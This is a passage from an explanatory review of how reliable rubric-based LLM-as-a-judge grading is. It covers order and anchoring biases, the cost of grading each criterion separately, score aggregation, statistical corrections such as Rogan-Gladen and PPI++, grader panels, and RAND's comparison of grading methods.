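More consistent verdicts weren't always better, though. After SARA training, Qwen3-8B's whole-list verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 73.1% of the time, down from 77.3%. SARA also changes the model's weights, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use it.

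### Earlier verdicts in the same session

In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested what happens when a model judges one item after another in the same session. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged each item alone, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with scripted answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged each item ten times in each condition.

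In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's most common answer after the earlier questions differed from its most common answer without them. Random variation probably explains only a small part of this, because the models usually gave the same answer all ten times when they judged an item alone. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since some items were deliberately borderline.

The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. "Production-ready" is arguably the vaguest of the three standards, and five people who sorted the items into clear and borderline cases agreed least about the code. Earlier items may therefore influence the verdict more when the criterion is vague, but three questions are too few to establish this.

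#### Which way the verdicts moved

In Temkit's figures, "yes" answers became more common after every kind of run, by about 11 percentage points after mostly "no", 10 after an even split and 5 after mostly "yes". This conflicts with the abstract, which describes a pull towards the prevailing answer. Such a pull would make "no" more likely after a run of "no" answers.

The confusion comes from how the paper scores bias. The score is the change in "no" answers after the first two kinds of run, but the change in "yes" answers after the third. A negative score after a run of "no" therefore means *fewer* rejections, although the paper often treats it as meaning more.

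In one published example, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate all ten times when given the comment alone. When the comment followed ten earlier verdicts, most of them rejections, the model accepted it all ten times. The rejected comments were clearly bad, so a rude remark may have looked mild next to them.

Contrast can't fully explain this, because "yes" answers also became more common after runs of good items. Judging earlier items seems to have an effect whether they are good or bad. On code, GPT-4.1 Nano's rate of "yes" answers rose by 30 points after 50 evenly split verdicts, but by only 5 after 50 trivia questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the increases were 45 and 18 points.

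The scripted answers were always correct, so a run of "no" verdicts was also a run of bad items. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the earlier verdicts or the earlier items caused the shift. Separating the two would require a session in which the scripted answers approve bad code.

#### How large the effect was

The main effect size is d = −0.17, which is the average bias score (−0.054) divided by the standard deviation of the scores (about 0.32). The average shift was about a sixth of the typical variation from case to case, which researchers usually call a small effect.

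But the average understates how far the answers moved. A rise in "yes" answers counts as negative after two kinds of run and positive after the third, so the shifts partly cancel out. Measured as changes in "yes" answers, the shifts average a rise of about 9 percentage points.

Mostly "no" runs moved the answers about 1.5 times as far as mostly "yes" runs, regardless of direction. The effect size was more than twice as large for items a model had answered inconsistently when judging alone (−0.36) as for items it had always answered the same way (−0.15). It was twice as large for GPT-4.1 Nano (−0.34) as for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 (both −0.17).

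Five earlier questions had as much effect as 50. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so one earlier verdict might be enough. In a follow-up with two models, five mostly "no" turns had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn session, at the end or spread throughout. Temkit concludes that position doesn't matter, but the five turns may have added nothing, because the other 45 were evenly split between "yes" and "no", and a fully even session had already produced a shift of about the same size in these models.

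People who grade a stack of essays may also drift. Temkit did not compare model graders with human graders, so it is unclear whether the models drift more.

### Earlier scores for the same answer

Seeing a number can pull a person's next estimate towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated what share of United Nations members were African countries. They said 25% after a wheel of fortune landed on 10, and 45% after it landed on 65.

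In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in model graders. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The models saw each text with no background, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

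The full note lowered the average scores that seven of the eight models gave, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points. Drops of this size can turn a pass into a fail when a text is near the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and the share it passed fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

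It isn't clear that the value of the earlier score caused the drop. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5.0 with no background, 4.8 when it was presented as a revision, and about 4.4 when an earlier score was shown. It made little difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points, which looks more like true anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed a passing score, so they can't say whether one would make graders lenient.

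Using a genuine earlier score is sometimes reasonable. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. But developers regrade a revision to find out whether it has improved, which they can't learn from the old score.

The test closest to pass-fail grading used 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A weaker model had already given each case one of three labels, and people had supplied the correct label. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the weaker model's 222 mistakes when it didn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label for the 219 cases the weaker model had got right, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the false label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly by itself.

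The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1, asking it to work through the task step by step and warning it to ignore earlier scores and revision notes.

| Prompt | Change in a summary's score with the earlier score shown | Accuracy on rule checks without and with a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.43 | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% → 74.4% |

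The warning worked on the rule checks but not on the summary, and step-by-step analysis made the shift on the summary larger. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and more dependable than either method.

### A fresh session for each verdict

The safest approach is to grade each answer on each criterion in a new session. The grader should see the conversation that the answer belongs to, but no other criteria and no earlier verdicts or scores.

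Grading each criterion in a separate call takes over 48,000 calls for one model's answers to HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, compared with 5,000 calls when each conversation's criteria are graded together. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. The grader rereads the conversation for each criterion, but it writes about the same number of rationales in total, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

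Suppose a conversation and answer take up 2,000 tokens, and a rubric has ten criteria of 50 tokens each. The grader writes 100 tokens per criterion, and each token it writes costs five times as much as one it reads. Grading each criterion in a separate call would cost about 3.4 times as much as grading all ten in one call. For a coding record of 49,000 tokens, it would cost about nine times as much. Separate calls therefore add the most cost for long records, where grouping criteria also does the most harm. Some providers give a discount when several calls begin with the same text, so putting the conversation before the criterion can reduce the difference.

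Developers who can't make a separate call for every item could reserve separate calls for long records and for items on which the grader wavers. Temkit also suggests mixing items that are likely to pass with items that are likely to fail, but there is little evidence for this. When three models judged good items first and bad ones last, their "no" answers rose steadily, as an accurate grader's would. Mixing the items removed this trend, but the verdicts then differed more, on average, from those given in fresh sessions than they did with the sorted order.

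It is better to test grouping on the grader and material being used. A developer can grade a few hundred criteria with and without grouping, then have a person decide the cases where the verdicts differ, without knowing which method produced which verdict.

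## What grading errors do to a score, and what reduces them

Grading with a rubric produces a list of verdicts, which a rule combines into a score. That rule determines how much a wrong verdict changes the score.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose a user asks for a packed lunch for a child with a peanut allergy. The rubric gives critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1, as Tkachenko and colleagues do. The lunch must contain no peanuts (5), cost less than $4 (3), take less than ten minutes to make (3) and include fruit (1). One answer suggests a peanut butter sandwich but meets the other three criteria. Another meets every criterion except the fruit.

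| Rule | Answer with peanut butter | Answer without fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Share of criteria passed | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted points | 58% | 92% |
| Share passed, but zero if there are peanuts | 0% | 75% |

The answers score the same under the first two rules. Weights give them different scores, but the answer with the dangerous lunch still gets more than half the points. It gets zero only under the last rule, where a single criterion can fail the whole answer.

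Penalties can push a score below zero, and grading systems handle this differently. In *LEXRUBRIC*, the benchmark of Chinese legal questions, Chen and colleagues give each criterion between −10 and 10 points and let the total go negative. With one grader, the weakest model averaged slightly below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch's software raises negative scores to zero. This keeps scores between 0 and 1, but an answer that earned no points then gets the same score as one that gave seriously harmful advice.

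When a grader marks a criterion "cannot assess", the grading software can count it as failed, give partial credit or leave it out. Leaving it out removes the criterion from both the points earned and the points possible, so an answer that is too vague to judge can score higher than one with a clear mistake.

### How errors build up

If a grader gives ten verdicts on each answer, each verdict is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, then all ten verdicts are right on only about 60% of answers (0.95¹⁰). Real errors tend to cluster on difficult answers, so more answers are graded without any errors. In the extreme case, all ten verdicts would be wrong on 5% of answers and right on the other 95%.

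When every criterion must pass, these errors mostly cause good answers to fail. An answer that meets all ten criteria has a 40% chance of failing. An answer that breaks one criterion passes only if the grader misses that fault and gets the other nine right, which happens 3% of the time. If half the answers should pass and the other half each break one criterion, the reported pass rate is about 32% instead of 50%.

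Grading errors distort the share of criteria passed less. A perfect answer scores 95% on average, and an answer that meets half of the criteria averages 50%, because false passes and false fails cancel out. If the criteria are weighted, the effect of an error depends on the weight of the criterion. In the lunch example, a wrong verdict on peanuts changes the score by 42 points, while a wrong verdict on fruit changes it by 8.

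A criterion that can fail the whole answer needs the most reliable grading, especially if it rarely applies. Suppose a chatbot's lunch suggestion fails if it contains peanuts, 2 in 100 suggestions do, and the grader is right 95% of the time. The grader will catch about two dangerous lunches and wrongly reject about five safe ones, so most of its failing grades are mistakes. A person could quickly recheck those few failures, but wouldn't find the dangerous lunches that the grader passed.

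Longer rubrics also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore recommend using only as many criteria as necessary and leaving out basic ones that every model passes, since a noisy grader can only add errors on those.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Let *s* be the share of true passes that the grader passes, and *t* the share of true fails that it fails. The grader's passes consist of true passes that it recognised and true fails that it missed:

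observed pass rate = s × true pass rate + (1 − t) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers (s = 0.95), fails 80% of bad ones (t = 0.80), and passes 60% of all answers. The true pass rate is then (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. As a check, out of 100 answers the grader would pass about 51 of the 53 good ones and 9 of the 47 bad ones, for a total of 60.

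Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and point out that the same grader can overstate one model's pass rate and understate another's. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true pass rate is 80%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so a model with a true pass rate of 95% would score about 91%.

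#### The margin of error

Estimating *s* and *t* by comparing the grader with human labels adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader has judged 1,000 answers, and people have labelled another 100 true passes and 100 true fails. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 53% a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Having the grader judge a million answers would only reduce this to about 6 points, because the estimates of *s* and *t* would be no more precise.

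The usual margin of error, which treats the model's verdicts as correct, is much narrower than the corrected one and often misleading. In simulations with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, the usual 95% interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few rates where the errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

It may be better to use only human graders. If people graded 200 random answers in the example above, the margin would also be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a model grader adds anything to a fixed number of human labels. If *s* and *t* are equal, both must be above about 85% for the model to help. Even at 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.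 GPT-4.1 Mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

#### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by s + t − 1, which is twice the grader's balanced accuracy minus one. For a grader with a balanced accuracy of 55%, this is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give impossible results. In the example, an observed pass rate of 15% would give a corrected pass rate of −7%, which usually means that the sample was unlucky or that the grader's error rates have changed.

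The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases, so a corrected HealthBench score would estimate how often those physicians would pass the answers.

Finally, *s* and *t* must describe the verdict counted in the score. If every criterion must pass, *s* is the share of fully compliant answers that the grader passes on every criterion. For the grader that is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, *s* is 60%.

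### When errors change the ranking

If *s* and *t* are the same for every model, grading errors change the models' scores but not their order, except by chance. In the example, the observed rate is 0.75 times the true rate plus 20 points, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, but the better model still scores higher.

*LEXRUBRIC* comes close to this pattern. Chen and colleagues had four models grade answers from 18 models, including two of the graders. The table shows percentage scores for six of the 18.

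| Model that answered | Graded by Qwen3.6-27B | By GLM-5.1 | By Kimi K2.6 | By GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75.1 | 73.6 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 46.6 | 57.0 |
| Saul-7B-Instruct | 5.7 | 2.7 | −0.1 | 6.1 |

Kimi K2.6 gave the models scores about 6 to 13 points lower than those from the main grader, Qwen3.6-27B. But Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 each put 152 of the 153 possible pairs of models in the same order as the main grader, and GLM-5.1 reversed only two pairs. The choice of grader therefore affects a claim that the best model earns 75% of the points much more than a claim that it beats DeepSeek-R1.

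Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals to near ties. That fits three of the four, but in the fourth, GLM-5.1 was 0.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the main grader and about 3 points behind with GPT-5 as the grader. The near-perfect agreement on order is also less impressive than it sounds, because the scores run from 6% to 75% and almost any grader would put the weakest models last.

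Comparing the main grader with three legal experts is a harder test. On 50 questions answered by six fairly strong models, the grader and an expert ordered an average of 90% of the pairs of models the same way, but they agreed on only 79.4% of individual verdicts (kappa 0.59). A grader can therefore disagree with an expert on about one verdict in five and still rank the models similarly, because each model's score averages over many verdicts.

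Two graders can also produce the same ranking but differ on whether a gap is statistically significant. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI research tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both ranked Google's first and OpenAI's second. The gap was 7 points and significant with Claude as the grader, but 4 points and not significant with Gemini.

#### When the grader treats models differently

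Rankings are least reliable when a grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose 60% of model A's answers and 55% of model B's deserve to pass. The grader passes 95% of the good answers from both, but it fails 80% of A's bad answers and only 65% of B's, because B's mistakes sound more convincing. It will then report pass rates of 65% for A and 68% for B, ranking B above A.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers: s + t − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's.

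| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same *s* and *t* for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate *s* and *t* | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made this much worse. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, short for "prediction-powered inference", got the order right but exaggerated the gap. It starts with each model's human-labelled pass rate and adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's pass rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. If the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the method relies mostly on the human labels.

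Checking the error rates first doesn't fully protect against this. On mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in the grader's error rates was small enough to be due to chance. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded a tie.

Lee and colleagues prefer the original formula to methods like PPI++ because PPI++ goes wrong if the labelled answers have a different true pass rate from the answers being scored. Fiedler prefers PPI++ because the formula with shared rates goes wrong if the grader treats models differently. Having people label a random sample of each model's own test answers avoids both problems, but every new model then needs new labels.

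Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing model-graded scores say whether and how the scores were corrected, how many labelled answers the correction used, and which models wrote those answers. They should also report *s* and *t* with margins of error, and say which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. When comparing models, they should show whether the grader's error rates differ between them. If the grader is weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

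### Clearer wording and examples

A correction fixes the average score but leaves individual verdicts wrong. Other remedies, such as changing the rubric, are meant to prevent the mistakes. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B used, then compared the models' scores with scores that people had given under the original rubrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank the answers identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

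In a test on student essays, GPT-4o and Llama were given three sample essays with scores and added context, and they graded each criterion in a separate call. Together, these changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria. The largest gain was for word choice in one set of essays, from 0.44 to 0.55. Llama benefited less consistently, and on three of the 13 criteria it did significantly worse with the examples and context than with separate calls alone.

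Their second task is closer to pass-fail grading, because the graders answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reply had followed instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.17 to 0.46 when each question had its own call, and adding examples raised it only to 0.47. Llama's rose from 0.17 to 0.45, then fell to 0.43 with examples. The examples came from other instructions with other questions, so they couldn't show the grader what separated a yes from a no on the question it was answering.

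Sharma and colleagues found similar results in *ResearchRubrics*, with small gains from examples and a large loss when a model expanded the criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, however, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote whole rubrics once, with instructions not to add requirements, and the graders' agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each of three datasets. A model can apparently tidy a rubric without damaging it, but tidier wording alone did not make the graders more accurate.

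### Dropping criteria

If graders can't apply a criterion consistently, the rubric's author can remove it. One simple rule keeps only the criteria on which every grader agreed about every answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, show why this removes too much. If *K* graders each make independent errors at a rate *e*, the chance that a criterion survives *M* answers is

((1 − e)^K + e^K)^M

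If three graders are each right 95% of the time, a perfectly clear criterion has a 21% chance of being kept after ten answers and a 5% chance after twenty. Under this rule, testing more answers mainly makes a criterion more likely to be thrown out, when it should give better information about the criterion.

One way to filter criteria is to score each by how often all the graders agree on it, using (answers with agreement + 1) / (answers + 2), and keep those above a chosen threshold. A criterion with agreement on seven of eight answers scores 8/10, or 0.80. The added numbers keep a criterion from getting a perfect score after only one or two answers. On one benchmark, this filter raised the kappa between the model graders' verdicts and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74. The method needs at least three graders.

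This doesn't mean that the graders improved. Removing the questions that students find hardest would also raise their marks. In a medical rubric, the contested criteria may include whether an answer was cautious enough, and a rubric without them would measure something narrower. Dropping a criterion that nobody can define makes sense, but if it matters, it is better to rewrite it or have people grade it.

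### Panels and labelled examples

Another remedy is to have several models grade the same answer and vote. Rao and Callison-Burch's software supports several voting rules, and the choice of rule matters as much as the number of graders. The table shows results for three graders with s = 0.95 and t = 0.80 whose errors are independent.

| Rule for passing | True passes that pass (*s*) | True fails that fail (*t*) |
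|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 95% | 80% |
| At least two of three pass it | 99% | 90% |
| All three pass it | 86% | 99% |
| Any one passes it | over 99% | 51% |

Someone who screens medical advice might require all three graders to pass an answer, and accept that many good answers will fail. Real panels gain less than the table suggests, because graders make some of the same mistakes. In *SLR-Eval*, using the majority of nine model verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement with the human reviewers by only about one percentage point.

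Labelled examples in the prompt can also help. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five student chemistry answers with the correct verdicts, balancing passes and fails so that it wouldn't learn to favour either. Its accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The verdicts also come in groups from the same students, so Rao and Callison-Burch don't treat the gain as statistically established.

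A much older and smaller model, RoBERTa, reached 86.8% on this task after training on the labelled student answers. A team with hundreds of labels for a fixed set of criteria may therefore get better results by training a grader than by putting a few examples in a prompt. Either way, the team has to set some labels aside for testing, because a grader will look too accurate on examples used in training or in the prompt.

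### RAND's comparison of grading methods

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested whether more elaborate grading methods are worth the trouble. They compared scores from five methods with expert scores on school essays, biology answers, responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

| Method | How it works | Result |
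|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The grader reads the whole scoring guide and gives one score | Best overall |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the guide with a role, stricter rules and examples | Worse |
| List of items | The grader judges each required element separately, yes or no, and software adds them up | No consistent advantage |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the guide into weighted sub-criteria | Consistently worse |
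| Prompt optimisation | Software tunes the instructions on invented examples | Worse |

The report's main figure is a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with the single rubric. This shows the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler method, because the weaker models in the comparison, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, also used a single rubric. The evidence for the simpler method is that the other four methods did no better overall when the same models used them.

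This is compatible with the advice to judge each criterion separately, because the tasks differ. Most of RAND's expert labels were overall scores, such as 1 to 6 for an essay. When a model splits "a well-argued essay" into sub-criteria and weights, it has to guess how the experts combined their impressions. In a pass-fail rubric, the criteria already exist and each has its own correct verdict. The list-of-items method is closest to grading with such a rubric, and Dev and colleagues think it may help small models and tasks with long lists.

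The models were also from the GPT-4.1 generation, and the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost and because their answers vary between runs. The result is still a good reason to try the plain method first. Two of the more elaborate methods used examples invented by a model, and the researchers suspect that tuning on these fitted the grader to patterns that didn't hold for real answers.

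### Agreement without human labels

Most of these remedies need human labels, which are expensive. *Agreement Without Alignment* tests a way to avoid them by using disagreement between model graders to find the unclear parts of a rubric and then having a model clarify those parts.

The procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into small clauses. HealthBench's 34 general criteria stay as they are.
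2. Five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give a verdict and a short rationale for each clause on a fifth of the material.
3. Software ranks the clauses by how often pairs of graders disagree.
4. The editor rewrites the most contested clauses, up to five at a time and never more than half. It sees the answers that split the graders and their rationales, and adds examples of clear passes and fails where it can.

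The graders then scored the rest of the material with the old and new rubrics. As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected, because almost any edit with examples might raise agreement. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting any final scores.

| Material | Agreement among graders, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among graders, compared with editing other clauses | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
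|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench answers, pass or fail | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies, mixed scales | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

(The first two columns of figures use Krippendorff's alpha. The last uses a different measure for each dataset, so its sizes aren't comparable with the others.)

Only the first two figures for news summaries met the standard the researchers had set for a real effect. The procedure had found the clauses that the graders read differently, and rewriting those clauses made the graders agree more with each other, but not with the experts who had scored the same summaries. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the others, although each of these differences could be due to chance.

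The HealthBench result is weaker evidence about pass-fail grading than it seems. The editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, and these covered 15% of the verdicts, so even a large improvement would have been hard to see. None of the five had a clear pass and a clear fail to use as examples. The clearest evidence therefore comes from a five-point scale. A small improvement on the summaries also remains possible, because the interval for the change in agreement with people runs from −0.037 to +0.021.

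#### Why graders can agree and still be wrong

Suppose a rubric clause has two reasonable readings, and the people who labelled the answers used the first. Three of the five graders also use the first reading, and two use the second. On answers where the readings give different verdicts, four of the ten pairs of graders agree, and 60% of the verdicts match the human label. The editor then rewrites the clause to make the second reading explicit, and all five graders follow it. On those same answers, every pair of graders now agrees, but none of their verdicts match the human label.

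Every pair of graders would also have agreed if the editor had chosen the first reading, so their agreement doesn't show which reading it chose. The editor was from the same family as three of the five graders, so it may have favored readings those three already shared.

Graders can agree on a mistake that isn't caused by how they interpret a criterion. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, the researchers wrote an answer made up only of such requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, then returned "true", which means a pass. GPT-6 Luna, from a different company, also passed it. A developer who checked only for disagreement between the two graders would have missed the error.

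#### What human labels add

Human labels show how the people whose judgment counts would apply a clause. The study recommends using disagreement among models to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels, or the original annotators' instructions, to decide what each clause should mean.

Finding out which of two readings of a rubric people follow needn't take many labels. The rubric's author can pick a dozen answers that pass under one reading and fail under the other, and ask people to grade them. If the grades match the same reading on ten of the twelve, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the author knows which wording to write. If the grades split evenly between the two readings, people don't share a reading, and the author has to choose one.

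A dozen disputed answers can't show how accurate the grader is overall, because they are the hardest cases and leave out mistakes that all the graders share. Estimating *s* and *t* requires a separate random sample, which should include answers that all the graders agreed on. Labels can't fix a criterion that tests for the wrong thing, as in some of the *MultiChallenge* tasks that Scale AI later revised, but people may notice the problem while labelling answers.
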